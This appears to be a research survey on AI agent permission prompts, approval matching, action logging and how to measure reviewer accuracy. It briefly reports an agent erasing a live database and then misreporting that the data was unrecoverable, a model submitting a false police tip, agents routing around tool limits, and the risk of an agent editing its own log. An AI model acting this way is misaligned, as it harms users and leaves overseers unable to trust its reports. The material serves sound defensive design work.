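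It also reports that 62% of users had either bypassed permissions at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. This figure combines people who switched off nearly every prompt with people who may only have allowed `npm test`, so it doesn't measure how many gave broad permission. The share of interactive sessions that began with permissions bypassed, 25%, is easier to interpret. In those sessions, the wording and layout of prompts hardly matter, because users almost never see them.

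These numbers measure what users did rather than what they remember doing, but they don't measure how much harm followed. Anthropic recommends bypassing permissions only in isolated environments, where the agent can't damage the user's machine, and some of the 25% may have followed that advice. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, a few of the 18 practitioners gave blanket approval but kept credentials or particular commands off-limits.

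When the automated reviewer is active, Claude Code suspends rules broad enough to run arbitrary code, since the agent could otherwise use them to skip the review. It restores these rules as soon as the user switches to another mode. If a user switches back to manual approval in December to be more careful, commands that match a `python *` rule from June may still run without a prompt.

### Why repeated approval is weak evidence of a preference

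Some research systems generalize from a user's past decisions without waiting for the user to choose "always allow". Two of the 21 permission systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed update their rules this way, and users can't prevent or reverse the update. Michael and Roesner object that this assumes "a one-time decision extrapolates to all future circumstances". Only six of the 21 systems clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those six allow it only between sessions.

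Ten approvals of the same kind of request may not be better evidence of what a user wants than one, because the later answers may involve less thought. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 33.6% of the surveyed practitioners said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but after seeing many similar requests, "I stopped caring". Another often approved requests because a deadline was close. *Let the Agent Do It?* concludes that a system should not treat repeated approval by itself as a sign that the user wants the same decision in future.

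In Anthropic's controlled study, testers approved about 95% of the clearly dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts. Software that learned from those answers would wrongly infer that people wanted the commands to run.

Past approvals may also have been given in different circumstances. A developer who has approved ten uploads to a private repository hasn't approved uploads to a public one. The two commands may look almost the same, and a system that learns from the command alone would miss that the repository is now public.

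Choosing "always allow" is stronger evidence of what the user wants, because the user has at least made a decision about the future. But they may only want to stop the interruptions. One practitioner complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of a faster tool. Other users, 22.4% of those surveyed, refuse blanket permission and prefer a prompt each time. A standing permission would reflect the user's wishes better if it expired, or if the harness prompted again when the destination changed. Yan tested another kind of standing rule, which users set in advance for categories of consequence, such as deleting or spending.

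### Matching an approval to what runs

Whatever unit an approval covers, the harness has to decide whether the user approved each later call. *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) offers a precise way to describe this decision, by separating what the user granted from the call the agent makes later. (This is Yang Wang, not the Wang who surveyed 21 agent products with Li and Tian.) The framework concerns ordinary use, with a well-behaved model and no attacker.

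A grant G consists of the person who gave it, the agent and session it applies to, the tool, and the scope, which is the pattern or exact command the user allowed. A call c consists of the agent and session making it, the tool, and the arguments. Grants and calls have to be separate because a standing permission for `npm test *` exists before the agent has composed any matching command.

Wang proposes recording seven fields for each approval. The invoice task shows what could go wrong if the harness ignored any of them:

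| Field | Possible mismatch |
|---|---|
| Person | A colleague's approval lets the agent send mail from the user's account |
| Agent | A helper agent relies on an approval the user gave to the main one |
| Session | An approval from last week's task covers today's |
| Tool | Permission to save a draft lets the agent send it |
| Arguments | The recipient changes after the user clicks |
| Scope | Permission for the March invoice covers the whole Finance folder |
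| Expiry | The approval remains valid long after the user has forgotten it |

The harness should run a call without asking again only if it passes two tests:

1. The call falls within the grant: D_G(c) = true.
2. Its effects stay within what the grant permits: E(c, σ) ⊆ Perm_G(c).

The first test, D_G(c), passes when the call's agent, session, tool and arguments all fit the grant. The second test, E(c, σ) ⊆ Perm_G(c), passes when every effect of the call belongs to Perm_G(c), the set of effects the grant permits. Here σ is the state of the computer when the call runs, including its settings and installed programs, and E(c, σ) is everything the call does in that state, including the effects of any other program it starts. A mismatch occurs if the harness runs the call without a new approval and either test fails.

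Suppose the user approves an email to Dana with the March invoice attached. If the harness sends it to Dan, the call fails the first test. If the harness sends it to Dana, but a forgotten setting in the mail account copies all outgoing messages to an outside archive, the call passes the first test because its arguments match what the user approved. It fails the second because the user approved sending the invoice only to Dana.

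The first test is fairly easy to automate, since the harness can compare the recorded fields with those of the new call. The second requires knowing what a call will do before it runs and deciding what the approval permitted, which users rarely state.

Matching keeps the harness within what the user approved, but neither test can make up for an approval that is too broad. The rule `python *` covers any command that starts a Python program, so it excludes almost no effects. If the user has bypassed permissions, almost every call passes both tests.

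### An approved commit that a hook widened

Wang tested this with a common programming task. In Git, a commit saves a snapshot of selected changes. The developer first chooses which changes to include, which Git calls staging them, and then runs a command such as `git commit -m "wip"`, where "wip" is a short label meaning work in progress. A project can also have a pre-commit hook, a small script that Git runs automatically before each commit. (It is separate from the hooks that a developer can add to Claude Code.)

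In the experiment, a rule in Claude Code allowed exactly `git commit -m "wip"`. The project's hook ran `git add -A`, which stages every changed file. Some real projects use such a hook for convenience. A file of scratch notes had an unstaged edit. The agent then worked on an ordinary coding task that ended in a commit.

In 9 of 20 runs (45%, with a 95% interval from 26% to 66%), the commit included the scratch notes. The hook added them when the agent ran the approved command, although the agent had not asked to include them.

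The approval did not work as intended in the other 11 runs either. In ten of them, the agent tried a narrower command, such as `git commit -m "wip" -- app.py`, which names the one file to save, but the harness refused it because the text did not match the rule. In the last run, the agent never tried to commit. Every commit that went through therefore included the notes, and the 45% measures how often the agent used the rule's exact wording.

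Eight of the nine commits used the approved command alone. In the ninth, the agent added `&& git status`, which displays the state of the project. Wang infers that Claude Code's matching tolerates extra text after an approved command, but the documentation suggests a more innocent explanation. The harness checks each part of a chained command separately and runs read-only Git commands without asking, so the first part matched the rule and the second probably needed no approval.

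Whether the widened commit counts as a fault depends on what the approval permitted. Wang holds that an approval covers what the command's text names or directly produces, which excludes files that a hook adds. A developer who wrote the hook might disagree, because the hook is meant to add every file. Wang acknowledges that this definition is a stated policy and that nobody asked users what they thought they were approving. The definition is most convincing when the user doesn't know the hook exists, which is plausible in a project with several contributors.

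The harm would usually be small at first, because a commit stays on the developer's machine until someone uploads it, and the developer can undo it before then. If the agent uploads it, everyone with access to the repository can read the notes.

To catch the problem with the commit, the harness would have to determine what the hook does before asking for approval. It could run the hook on a copy of the project and list the files the commit would contain, so that the user would see `scratch_notes.md` next to the code. Wang did not build anything like this and considers predicting effects an unsolved problem. Checking for changes since the approval would not have helped, because the hook was already there when the user approved the command. That check would catch other problems, such as an email draft whose text changes between the user's approval and the agent's call to send it.

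### What a signed approval record caught

Wang built a prototype for the first test. When the user grants permission, software combines the seven fields with a secret key to produce a code, and stores the code with the fields. Changing any field would produce a different code, and nobody can compute a valid one without the key. Before each shell command or web request, the software rebuilds the code from the details of the new call and blocks the call if the code doesn't match a stored one. For a standing permission, the arguments field contains the approved pattern, because the exact command doesn't exist yet.

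Wang first measured how often mismatches occurred in Claude Code without this record, and then replayed the same 118 runs with it:

| Mismatch | Without the record | With the record |
|---|---|---|
| A helper agent used the main agent's approval | 18 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| An approval from an earlier session covered a later one | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| A hook added a file to an approved commit | 9 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
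| An approved test command read a file its text did not name | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| The agent's description of a command omitted the affected file | 2 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| The agent used the shell to get around a limit on its web tool | 0 of 19 | 0 of 19 |

The record eliminated the mismatches between agents and between sessions because a stored field differed from the new call in both cases. It also blocked both kinds in all six live sessions Wang ran. It stopped one of the nine widened commits, the one ending in `&& git status`, because it required the command to match the rule exactly. The harness already blocked the attempts to use the shell in place of the web tool, so the record made no difference there.

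The record could not stop the other eight commits because all seven fields (person, agent, session, tool, command, scope and expiry) still matched what the user had approved. Git started the hook after the check, in a separate process that the record does not describe. The test command had the same problem because a script in the project's settings made it read the extra file. In one live session, the prototype followed its own rules correctly when it approved the commit, but the commit still included the scratch notes.

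An approved command can also have effects that its text does not show. Wang gave the agent permission to use `cat`, which displays a file, but set up the computer to find a different program with the same name first. In all 20 runs, that program also wrote to a configuration file. In one run, the model declined to change the file because it had permission only to read, although its last read had already changed it. Wang did not replay these runs with the signed record, but the command would still match the approved one, so the record would presumably allow it.

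The two complete successes are also less clear-cut than they look in the table. According to Claude Code's documentation, choosing "don't ask again" for a shell command creates a rule that applies to future sessions, so using it in a later session is what the user asked for. Wang treats this as a mismatch because the study's policy limits every approval to the session in which the user gave it, unless the settings specify otherwise. Under that policy, the signed record turns standing permissions into session permissions. Some users might want this, but it would bring back many of the prompts they had tried to avoid. The test was also artificial, because Wang inserted a made-up identifier for the earlier session instead of recording an approval in one real session and using it in another.

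The same question arises with helper agents. Someone who lets the main agent run a script may not mind if it delegates the job, particularly if the script and its arguments stay the same. None of the six live sessions completed its task after the prototype blocked a call, partly because the instructions ruled out the obvious alternative. Wang did not test whether the record could allow legitimate delegation while blocking unauthorised delegation. The effect on the legitimate approval rate is therefore unknown, and a product team would need to measure it before adopting the design.

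It would also need to protect the key, which the prototype kept in a file that the agent's own user account could read. The stored fields could also go in a log to show what the user had approved.

The percentages do not estimate how often these problems occur in everyday work, because Wang set up each project so that a particular mismatch could happen. The runs also shared background information from earlier sessions, so they were not fully independent. All of them used one harness, Claude Code, with one model. Wang tried to repeat the work on Codex but could not observe approvals of individual calls when running it from a script. In that mode, the user seems to choose a sandbox level once, and the agent then acts freely within it, so there is no approval of a single call to compare with what runs.

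## Should the record be written before or after the tool runs?

A harness should write an intent record before the tool runs and an outcome record afterward. Matching a call to its approval, as Wang's prototype did, establishes whether the call may run, but not whether it ran. If the harness stores only one of the two records, a crash at the wrong time can leave users unable to tell whether the agent has spent their money.

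### What each log entry proves

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a print shop's invoice for £480 through a connector to a payment service. Six events follow, and the harness can log each of them:

| Event | What a record of it establishes | What is lost without it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The model asked to pay the print shop £480 | Whether a wrong amount came from the model or from later software |
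| Text displayed | What was on the user's screen | Whether the user could have spotted a problem |
| Decision | Who or what allowed the call, and when | Whether a person, a standing permission or an automated reviewer was responsible |
| Dispatch | The harness was about to send this exact call | Whether the payment might have gone out |
| Result | What the payment service replied | Whether the service accepted the request |
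| Effect | What changed at the payment service | Whether the reply was accurate |

The displayed text is easy to leave out of the log because it seems recoverable from the call, but the harness can't always reconstruct it. For example, the prompt might have read "Pay the print shop?" without an amount. If the log contains only the £480 call and the user's approval, the user will seem to have carelessly approved an amount they never saw. A stored copy of the prompt would show that the amount was missing, though it wouldn't prove that anyone read the prompt.

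The record needs separate entries for a tool's reported result and its actual effect, because the reported result can be wrong. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes three attempts to interrupt a 30-second command in Joshi's own harness. Each time, the harness immediately returned the result "aborted before completion", but the command kept running and finished its work.

The agent's own account is even weaker evidence. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides, describes how an agent on the coding platform Replit erased a live database in July 2025. The agent then claimed the data was unrecoverable, but the restore worked. The slides advise developers to check each record against the outside service instead of relying on the agent's report.

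### Write-ahead logging

Database engineers faced a similar problem before agents existed. Moving £480 between two accounts means changing two balances, and a crash between the two changes would leave the money missing. *LogAct* (2026) compares the needs of agents with write-ahead logging, in which the database records a description of the changes before applying them. After a restart, it reads the log and either completes the transfer or reverses it.

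A harness can copy the first half of this method but not the second. A database can safely repeat a logged change because it controls the data and can tell whether the change was already made. Agents act on services that belong to someone else, and *LogAct* notes that agents have no predefined way to undo their actions. A harness that repeated a logged payment without checking might pay twice, so its log can only identify which actions need checking.

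Adapted for an agent, the method has seven steps:

1. Fix the exact call and give it a unique identifier.
2. Get a decision from the user, a rule or an automated reviewer. If the answer is no, log the refusal and stop.
3. Store an intent record containing the identifier, the call and the source of the approval. Wait for confirmation that the record is safe.
4. If storing fails, do not run the tool.
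5. Run the tool, sending the identifier as a request number if the outside service accepts one.
6. Store an outcome record under the same identifier.
7. After a restart, find every intent record that has no outcome, and ask the outside service about it before doing anything else.

The blog post *Your Agent Needs a Write-Ahead Log* (2026) recommends a similar sequence but adds a check between steps 5 and 6, in which the harness queries the outside service again to confirm that the expected change is there. The outcome record then includes the effect as well as the reply.

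If the harness doesn't wait at step 3, it may run the tool with nothing saved. Stately's *event log*, a documentation page for a library used to build agents, describes both options. In write-ahead mode, a failed write stops the run. In the other mode, the library passes each entry to the developer's code and doesn't wait for it. Both modes produce the same log when nothing goes wrong, so a developer might not notice the difference until something does.

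Joshi distinguishes two meanings of "stored." Handing a record to the operating system protects it if the harness crashes. Forcing it onto the disk also protects it in a power cut but takes longer, a delay that is easy to justify for a payment.

### A payment interrupted by a crash

In this example, the harness crashes just after the payment service has paid the print shop:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
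| 14:03:10 | The agent proposes to pay the print shop £480 |
| 14:03:11 | The approval prompt appears |
| 14:03:25 | The user approves |
| 14:03:26 | The harness stores intent record P-82 and sends the request |
| 14:03:27 | The payment service pays the print shop |
| 14:03:28 | The harness crashes before it can store the reply |
| 14:10:00 | The user restarts the harness |

What an investigator can work out at 14:10 depends on when the harness writes its log:

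| Logging | What the investigator finds | What they can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Only before | An intent record for £480 | The user approved the payment, and it may have gone out |
| Only after | Nothing | Nothing, since the log looks as if the agent never tried to pay |
| Both | Intent record P-82 with no outcome record | The payment may have gone out, and someone needs to check it |

The first and third logs contain the same entry for payment P-82, but it is more useful in the third. If the harness only logs before the tool runs, every successful payment looks just like P-82, and the investigator has to check them all. When the harness also logs afterward, only unfinished actions lack an outcome.

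The log for P-82 would be identical if the harness had crashed at 14:03:26, after storing the intent record but before sending the request, and no money had moved. The correct status is therefore "unknown". Recording the payment as failed could lead the agent to pay again, while recording it as complete might leave the print shop unpaid. More careful logging can't entirely remove the gap between an effect and the record of its result. *L3M* (2026) describes a harness that stores its records before acting and acknowledges that a crash can still occur in that gap.

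The harness also needs to pass this uncertainty on to the model. Joshi's harness fills in the missing result with "outcome unknown, check before repeating". If the model received an ordinary error message instead, it could reasonably try again. Joshi observed a stricter design in other harnesses, which refuse new messages in that conversation until the user has acknowledged the interrupted work.

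### Resolving an unknown outcome without paying twice

The harness can query the payment service for the status of P-82. If the service reports a payment, the harness stores that as the outcome and continues. If the service reports no payment, that result is less conclusive, because the request could still be on its way.

A unique request number makes it safe to try again. When the service receives a second request numbered P-82, it returns the result of the first one and doesn't make another payment. Engineers call this property idempotency. Retrying is safe only if the service checks for repeated numbers and the harness saved the number before sending the original request. If the harness didn't save it, it would generate a new number after restarting, and the service would treat the retry as a second payment.

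Some recovery software reruns interrupted calls despite this uncertainty. *agent-sdk 0.9.2*, another library for building agents, stores a record before each tool runs, according to its source code on docs.rs. If it later finds a call that started but never finished, it logs a warning and runs the call again. Rerunning a search is fine, but rerunning a payment that has no request number could pay the print shop twice, even with a correct intent record.

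Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, measured how much each safeguard contributes. Xu built a runtime that sent agents' actions to a small test service, then interrupted them, for example by crashing the runtime after the service had acted. Xu used a separate record at the service to count the actions that had really taken place. Xu ran 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux.

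The full system stored intent and outcome records, used request numbers, and queried the service after a crash. Across 200 crashes and repeated requests, it never carried out an action twice. Each of three simpler versions did so 117 times, including one that kept an ordinary log.

Xu then removed parts of the full system:

- Without the query to the service, no action ran twice, but the outcome remained unknown after all 100 crashes that followed an effect. With the query, none remained unknown.
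- Without the intent and outcome records, no action ran twice either. But in 170 of 170 trials, the service had acted and the runtime had no final record of it. The runtime recovered correctly from 200 of 300 faults, compared with 300 of 300 for the full system.

Preventing a double payment is therefore a separate problem from finding out whether the first payment went through. Request numbers can prevent the double payment and still leave the user not knowing whether the print shop was paid.

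A service that doesn't accept request numbers may still prevent some repeats if it can make a change only when an item is in a particular state. In a follow-up test with lost or delayed replies, the simpler versions repeated all 66 actions that added an alert or updated a ticket. They repeated none of the 34 that changed a case only if it was in a particular state, because the first attempt had already changed the state. An instruction to pay an invoice only if it is still unpaid would work the same way.

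These failure rates don't predict how often real agents pay twice, because Xu caused every fault on purpose. The trials also reused 24 invented cases, and the test service was built to honour request numbers. A real service that ignored them would remove much of the protection.

Retrying may also need a new approval. In the scheme UT Austin teaches, an approval expires after 15 minutes and contains a one-time code, which the software uses up before it acts. After the crash, the approval for P-82 would be used up even if no money had moved. The safe course is to ask the user again and warn them that the first payment may have gone through, so they know to check their account before approving.

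### A log entry doesn't hold an action back

If the harness waits for the record to be stored before it runs the tool, it guarantees that a record will exist, but someone has a chance to refuse the action only if the harness also waits for a decision. For example, if a standing permission covers a payment, the harness can store a complete and accurate intent record and send the money a few milliseconds later, before anyone could have read the entry.

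In Xu's test, the least protected version of the system carried out all 100 actions whose authorisation was invalid. A version that checked authorisation first but kept no lasting record of its actions carried out none of them. The full system also carried out none, so its extra logging prevented no additional unauthorised actions there.

An intent record should include the source of the approval. "Approved" could mean that the user clicked a button, that a rule set months earlier matched the call, or that an automated reviewer allowed it. An investigator who can't tell these apart may blame a person who never saw the request.

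### Who can alter the log?

If the agent can run commands under the same user account as the harness, it can probably edit the harness's log file as well. An administrator covering up a mistake could do the same. Hash chaining makes such changes detectable. A hash is a short code that software computes from a piece of data, and almost any change to the data produces a different code. In the design described in *aiAuthZ* (2026), the hash of entry *n* is:

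hₙ = SHA-256(hₙ₋₁, n, contents of entry n)

SHA-256 is a standard hash function, and hₙ₋₁ is the hash of the previous entry. If someone changes £480 to £48 in entry 41, the entry no longer matches its hash. If they recompute that hash, it no longer matches the copy in entry 42, and so on to the end of the log. A deleted entry leaves a gap in the numbering.

Someone who controls the whole log can still recompute every hash after the change and produce a chain with no breaks. *aiAuthZ* points out that this is detectable only if a copy of the latest hash is kept somewhere that person can't alter. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) similarly points out that a company running its own append-only log can offer evidence of tampering, but outsiders still have to trust the company.

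Hash chaining also doesn't detect events the harness never recorded. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment that planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log a harness kept about itself. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, while a log kept outside the harness revealed all 28. The chain could only confirm that the entries hadn't changed since the harness wrote them, and the harness's log was false or incomplete from the start.

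The payment service's own transaction list is an outside log of this kind. If it contains a £480 payment with no matching intent record, the harness has either lost the record or acted without writing one. Regularly comparing the transaction list with the harness's records would probably reveal more missing entries than stronger cryptography in the harness would.

### Delay and privacy

Careful logging slows an agent down. On Linux, Xu's full system completed about 42 actions a second, compared with 319 for the simplest version. On a Windows machine with slower storage, the rates were 3 and 21, and the median action took about 91 milliseconds longer with the full system. The tests didn't separate the delay caused by the log from the delay caused by the other safeguards.

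A person answering a prompt would never notice a 91-millisecond delay, but it matters more when an agent makes thousands of calls under a standing permission. Joshi's rule reduces the total delay by requiring a record beforehand only for calls with side effects, so file reads don't have to wait for the log.

Requiring complete records can also leave work unfinished. When Xu made evidence storage fail, the full system left 75 of 100 actions unresolved. It stored this evidence after sending the action to the service, so refusing to close the record couldn't undo the action. A failed write at step 3 causes much less trouble because the tool hasn't run yet.

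The privacy risk is harder to reduce. An exact intent record for an email contains the recipient, the text and perhaps the attachment, so the log holds a second copy of the user's correspondence. OpenAI advises organisations to keep references and details of decisions, and to minimise or redact sensitive content.

One compromise is to store a hash of the attachment instead of the file. An investigator who still has the invoice can confirm it is the one the agent sent, but can't recover its contents from the hash if the invoice is gone. A plain hash of something guessable, such as a payment amount, also offers little privacy, because anyone can hash likely amounts until one matches.

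The system in *aiAuthZ* stores the content encrypted and erases it after a set period. The entry stays, with its decision and a hash of the content, so the chain remains intact. Investigators have the full text while a dispute is most likely, and only the remaining entry afterwards. Somebody has to choose the period, and a 60-day limit would have expired before Anthropic found the false tip described below.

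### What guidance recommends and what products log

OpenAI's August 2026 guide recommends that organisations log at least who started the task, which agent acted, the relevant context and policy, the tool action and its destination, any approvals, and the result and its material effect. OpenAI wants investigators to be able to tell whether a control blocked an unsafe attempt or an unauthorised effect occurred. The list covers most of the six events, but it doesn't specify which entries the harness must store before the tool runs.

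UT Austin's slides are more specific about timing. They divide the record, which they call a receipt, into three parts:

| Stage | What the receipt contains |
|---|---|
| Before | The exact intent, a hash of the state it was based on, the predicted effects and a way to reverse or compensate for them |
| At execution | The approval, the conditions the software rechecked, and the tool and credential it used |
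| After | The identifiers of whatever the action created or changed, the observed effects and the results of any checks |

Storing predicted and observed effects together is particularly useful. If the agent predicted one invoice payment and the service shows two, a reader can see the mismatch without reconstructing the task.

*AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, tells developers to record the reviewer's identity, when the reviewer received and answered the request, the operation, the decision and any escalation. Before notifying the reviewer, developers should also store the full context, including the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the potential consequences. This preserves the information the reviewer had available, but it stores far more content than OpenAI's advice would allow. AWS suggests limiting access to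 the stored context to the authenticated system the reviewer uses, or to links that expire quickly.

AWS's products supply only part of this record. Step Functions, a service that can pause a workflow until someone approves it, sends its history to a log only if the developer has turned logging on. Reviewers normally answer through a separate application, which holds the credentials and passes on the decision, so the developer has to make that application log the reviewer's identity and reasons. AgentCore, a service for running agents, records what the agent did, and AWS tells developers to combine that trace with the application's log. If the two don't share an identifier, developers may have to match approvals to outcomes by comparing timestamps.

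### What Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically. It doesn't require a record of intent before each action or, as *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes, cryptographic protection against tampering. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard logging format with the Act in mind, including hash chaining and a field for the outcome. It is a draft that expires in February 2027, and no company has to follow it.

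"High-risk" is a legal category that includes systems that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. An agent that pays a print shop isn't high-risk merely because it acts on its own. The company that develops a high-risk system must build in the logging, and organisations that use the system must keep any logs they control for at least six months.

The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing that date, to December 2027 at the latest for systems such as those used in hiring and credit. Companies need to check the amended timetable before assuming the duties already bind them.

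### A false police tip that went unnoticed for 72 days

At 11:27 pm on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. It wrote "I may have information regarding this case" and claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable.

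The model had been inventing example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't rule out submitting forms. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the submission of a sensitive form among four kinds of unintended behaviour and describes the real-world impact of the known cases as minimal.

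A record of the tip existed throughout. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found it in the website's own files after Anthropic's call. Until then, nobody there had a reason to look for a message from an AI model among the spam. Anthropic evidently also had records of the run, since it could later quote the tip and the model's instructions.

Neither an intent record nor a search for missing outcomes would necessarily have led to an earlier discovery. The form went through, so a complete log would have contained matching intent and outcome entries, like those for any other successful action. To notice the problem, someone at Anthropic would have had to read the text of the form, or at least a list of the outside websites where the model had submitted forms.

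## How can the quality of approvals be measured?

The approval rate is easy to collect, but it is almost useless for judging whether a reviewer can tell a dangerous request from a harmless one. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests in a month, 5 of them dangerous. Ana refuses 4 of the dangerous requests and, by mistake, 5 harmless ones, so she approves 99.1%. Ben doesn't read the prompts and refuses 30 at random, so he approves 97%. Ben's lower approval rate makes him look more careful than Ana, although on average he catches only 0.15 of the 5 dangerous requests.

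Harmless requests make up 99.5% of the total, so they almost entirely determine both the approval rate and accuracy. Ana makes 994 correct decisions out of 1,000, while somebody who approved everything would make 995.

The two rates from the four-interface study avoid this by counting unsafe and acceptable requests separately.

| Reviewer | Approval rate | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate |
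|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 99.1% | 20% | 99.5% |
| Ben, on average | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Someone who approves everything | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Someone who refuses everything | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Neither rate is much use alone. A user who refuses every request has an unsafe approval rate of zero, but the agent can't do any work. Putting a red warning on every prompt could have part of the same effect by making users refuse more requests, including safe ones. For this reason, Yan reported two separate figures for each permission design: the share of overreach it blocked and the share of required actions it let through.

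### Better judgement or more suspicion?

When the unsafe approval rate falls, reviewers may have become better at recognising dangerous requests or more suspicious of all requests. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, provides a separate measure of each change. It assumes that each request arouses some level of suspicion in the reviewer. Dangerous requests arouse more suspicion on average, but some safe requests arouse more than some dangerous ones. The reviewer refuses a request when suspicion passes a threshold.

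Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the two averages:

d' = z(refusal rate for unsafe requests) − z(refusal rate for acceptable requests)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Ben refuses 3% of both kinds of request, so his d' is 0. Ana's d' is z(80%) − z(0.5%), or about 3.4.

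Bias describes where the threshold lies. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the theory to people checking AI-assisted work, gives the usual formula:

c = −½ × [z(refusal rate for unsafe requests) + z(refusal rate for acceptable requests)]

When c is 0, the two kinds of mistake are equally common. A positive c means the reviewer is reluctant to refuse, and a negative c means the reviewer refuses readily.

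An interface can change bias without changing accuracy. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found that people using different forms of AI advice were about equally accurate, but those who received a recommendation required less evidence before deciding, and expertise didn't prevent this. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studied language models as overseers, notes that an overseer's accuracy score can rise because it has become better at detecting problems or because it has become more inclined to report them. A designer would want to respond differently to each.

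Hossain and colleagues' study of four interfaces provides enough data to calculate both measures. With the conventional prompt, people refused 54 of 120 unsafe requests (45%) and 10 of 120 acceptable ones (8.3%). Their d' was therefore −0.126 + 1.383, or about 1.26.

| Interface | Unsafe requests refused | Acceptable requests refused | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 54 of 120 | 10 of 120 | 1.26 | 0.75 |
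| Exact action | 68 of 120 | 12 of 120 | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Chronological log | 81 of 120 | 15 of 120 | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Ledger | 91 of 120 | 17 of 120 | 1.77 | 0.19 |

People with the fuller interfaces were better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones and were also more willing to refuse. If people with the ledger had made the same number of wrong refusals as they did, but with the conventional prompt's d' of 1.26, they would have refused about 57% of the unsafe requests. They actually refused 76%. Greater willingness to refuse therefore accounts for about 12 of the 31 percentage points gained over the conventional prompt, and better judgement accounts for the rest.

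That split is rough because the d' values are uncertain. The difference between the ledger and the conventional prompt is 0.52, with a 95% interval from about zero to 1.06 if we treat all the decisions as independent. Each person made 12 decisions, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

The calculation also pools 20 people per interface, which can make them look worse at telling requests apart than any of them is. For example, suppose a strict reviewer refuses 98% of unsafe requests and 50% of acceptable ones, while a lenient reviewer refuses 50% of unsafe requests and 2% of acceptable ones. Each has a d' of about 2, but their combined refusal rates are 74% and 26%, which give a d' of 1.3. Pooling also hides whether everyone read with moderate care or a few people read everything while the rest clicked through, and it mixes obvious violations with subtle ones.

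Calculating d' for each person would avoid some of this, but each participant saw only six unsafe requests. Someone who refused all six has a refusal rate of 100%, and z(100%) is infinite. The standard correction adds half to the number of refusals and one to the number of requests, so 6 of 6 becomes 6.5 of 7, or 93%. With six requests of each kind, the highest possible d' would then be 2.9, for a reviewer who made no mistakes.

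Bias is unlikely to carry over from a study like this to ordinary use, because the best threshold depends on how common unsafe requests are and what each mistake costs. Counting only the costs of mistakes, a reviewer should refuse when the odds that the evidence gives in favour of danger exceed this ratio:

(acceptable requests ÷ unsafe requests) × (cost of a wrong refusal ÷ cost of a wrong approval)

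*Oversight Has a Capacity* assumes in its model that missing a forbidden action is 50 times as bad as a false alarm. At that ratio, participants in the four-interface study, where half the requests were unsafe, should have refused every request unless the evidence favoured safety by more than 50 to 1. In Ana's month, 199 requests are acceptable for every dangerous one, so she should refuse only if the evidence favours danger by more than about 4 to 1 (199/50). She would therefore be right to refuse less readily than the participants did, even if she judged each request equally well.

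### Planting test requests

A team can't calculate these measures from ordinary logs, because nobody has labelled the requests as safe or unsafe. If 5 in every 1,000 requests are dangerous, the team would also need about 4,000 requests to collect 20 dangerous ones, and it would probably overlook any that someone approved without visible damage. The practical alternative is to plant requests whose correct answer the team already knows.

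*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes a standard way for banks to describe their agents and outlines a check it calls habituation testing. The bank occasionally inserts a proposal that is materially wrong but harmless, such as a payment request with an extra zero, and blocks it before it can take effect. The framework counts an agent as requiring human approval only if the records show that people actually review its requests. If reviewers approve by reflex, it classifies the agent as more autonomous than its settings imply.

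*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes similar tests for companies whose agents do AI research. The tests would measure how often staff override deliberately flawed proposals, and how many planted flaws, such as code with a hidden backdoor, get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. The second measure matters most for safety, but it can't show whether the reviewers contributed anything, because the count would be zero if the monitors caught every flaw on their own.

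A team could run its own tests as follows:

1. Base each unsafe test on a real incident or near miss, and write an acceptable request that looks similar. The acceptable version reveals people who refuse anything unusual.
2. Have several people label the tests independently, and discard any they disagree about.
3. Insert the tests at random times, in the same format as other requests.
4. Make each test a separate request with no tool behind it, so that neither answer can reach a connector. Keep the exchange out of the agent's context.
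5. Tell the reviewer immediately afterwards that it was a test, and explain the correct answer.
6. Mark the entry as a test in a log that reviewers can't see in advance, so that later audits don't mistake it for a real action.

Independent labelling matters because people disagree about what is dangerous. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, language models simulated three reviewers with different roles, who labelled the same 125 agent actions. The cautious reviewer considered 45 of them safe and the pragmatic one 87. Agreement among the three was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

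A single disputed test item can distort the result. In Yan's study, the 34 people who had to approve every action refused 60% of the overreaching actions and about 6% of the required ones, for a d' of about 1.8. Yan labelled a call to the airport to confirm a flight as overreach, but many users would welcome that call, and 30 of the 34 approved it. Excluding it raises d' to about 2.0.

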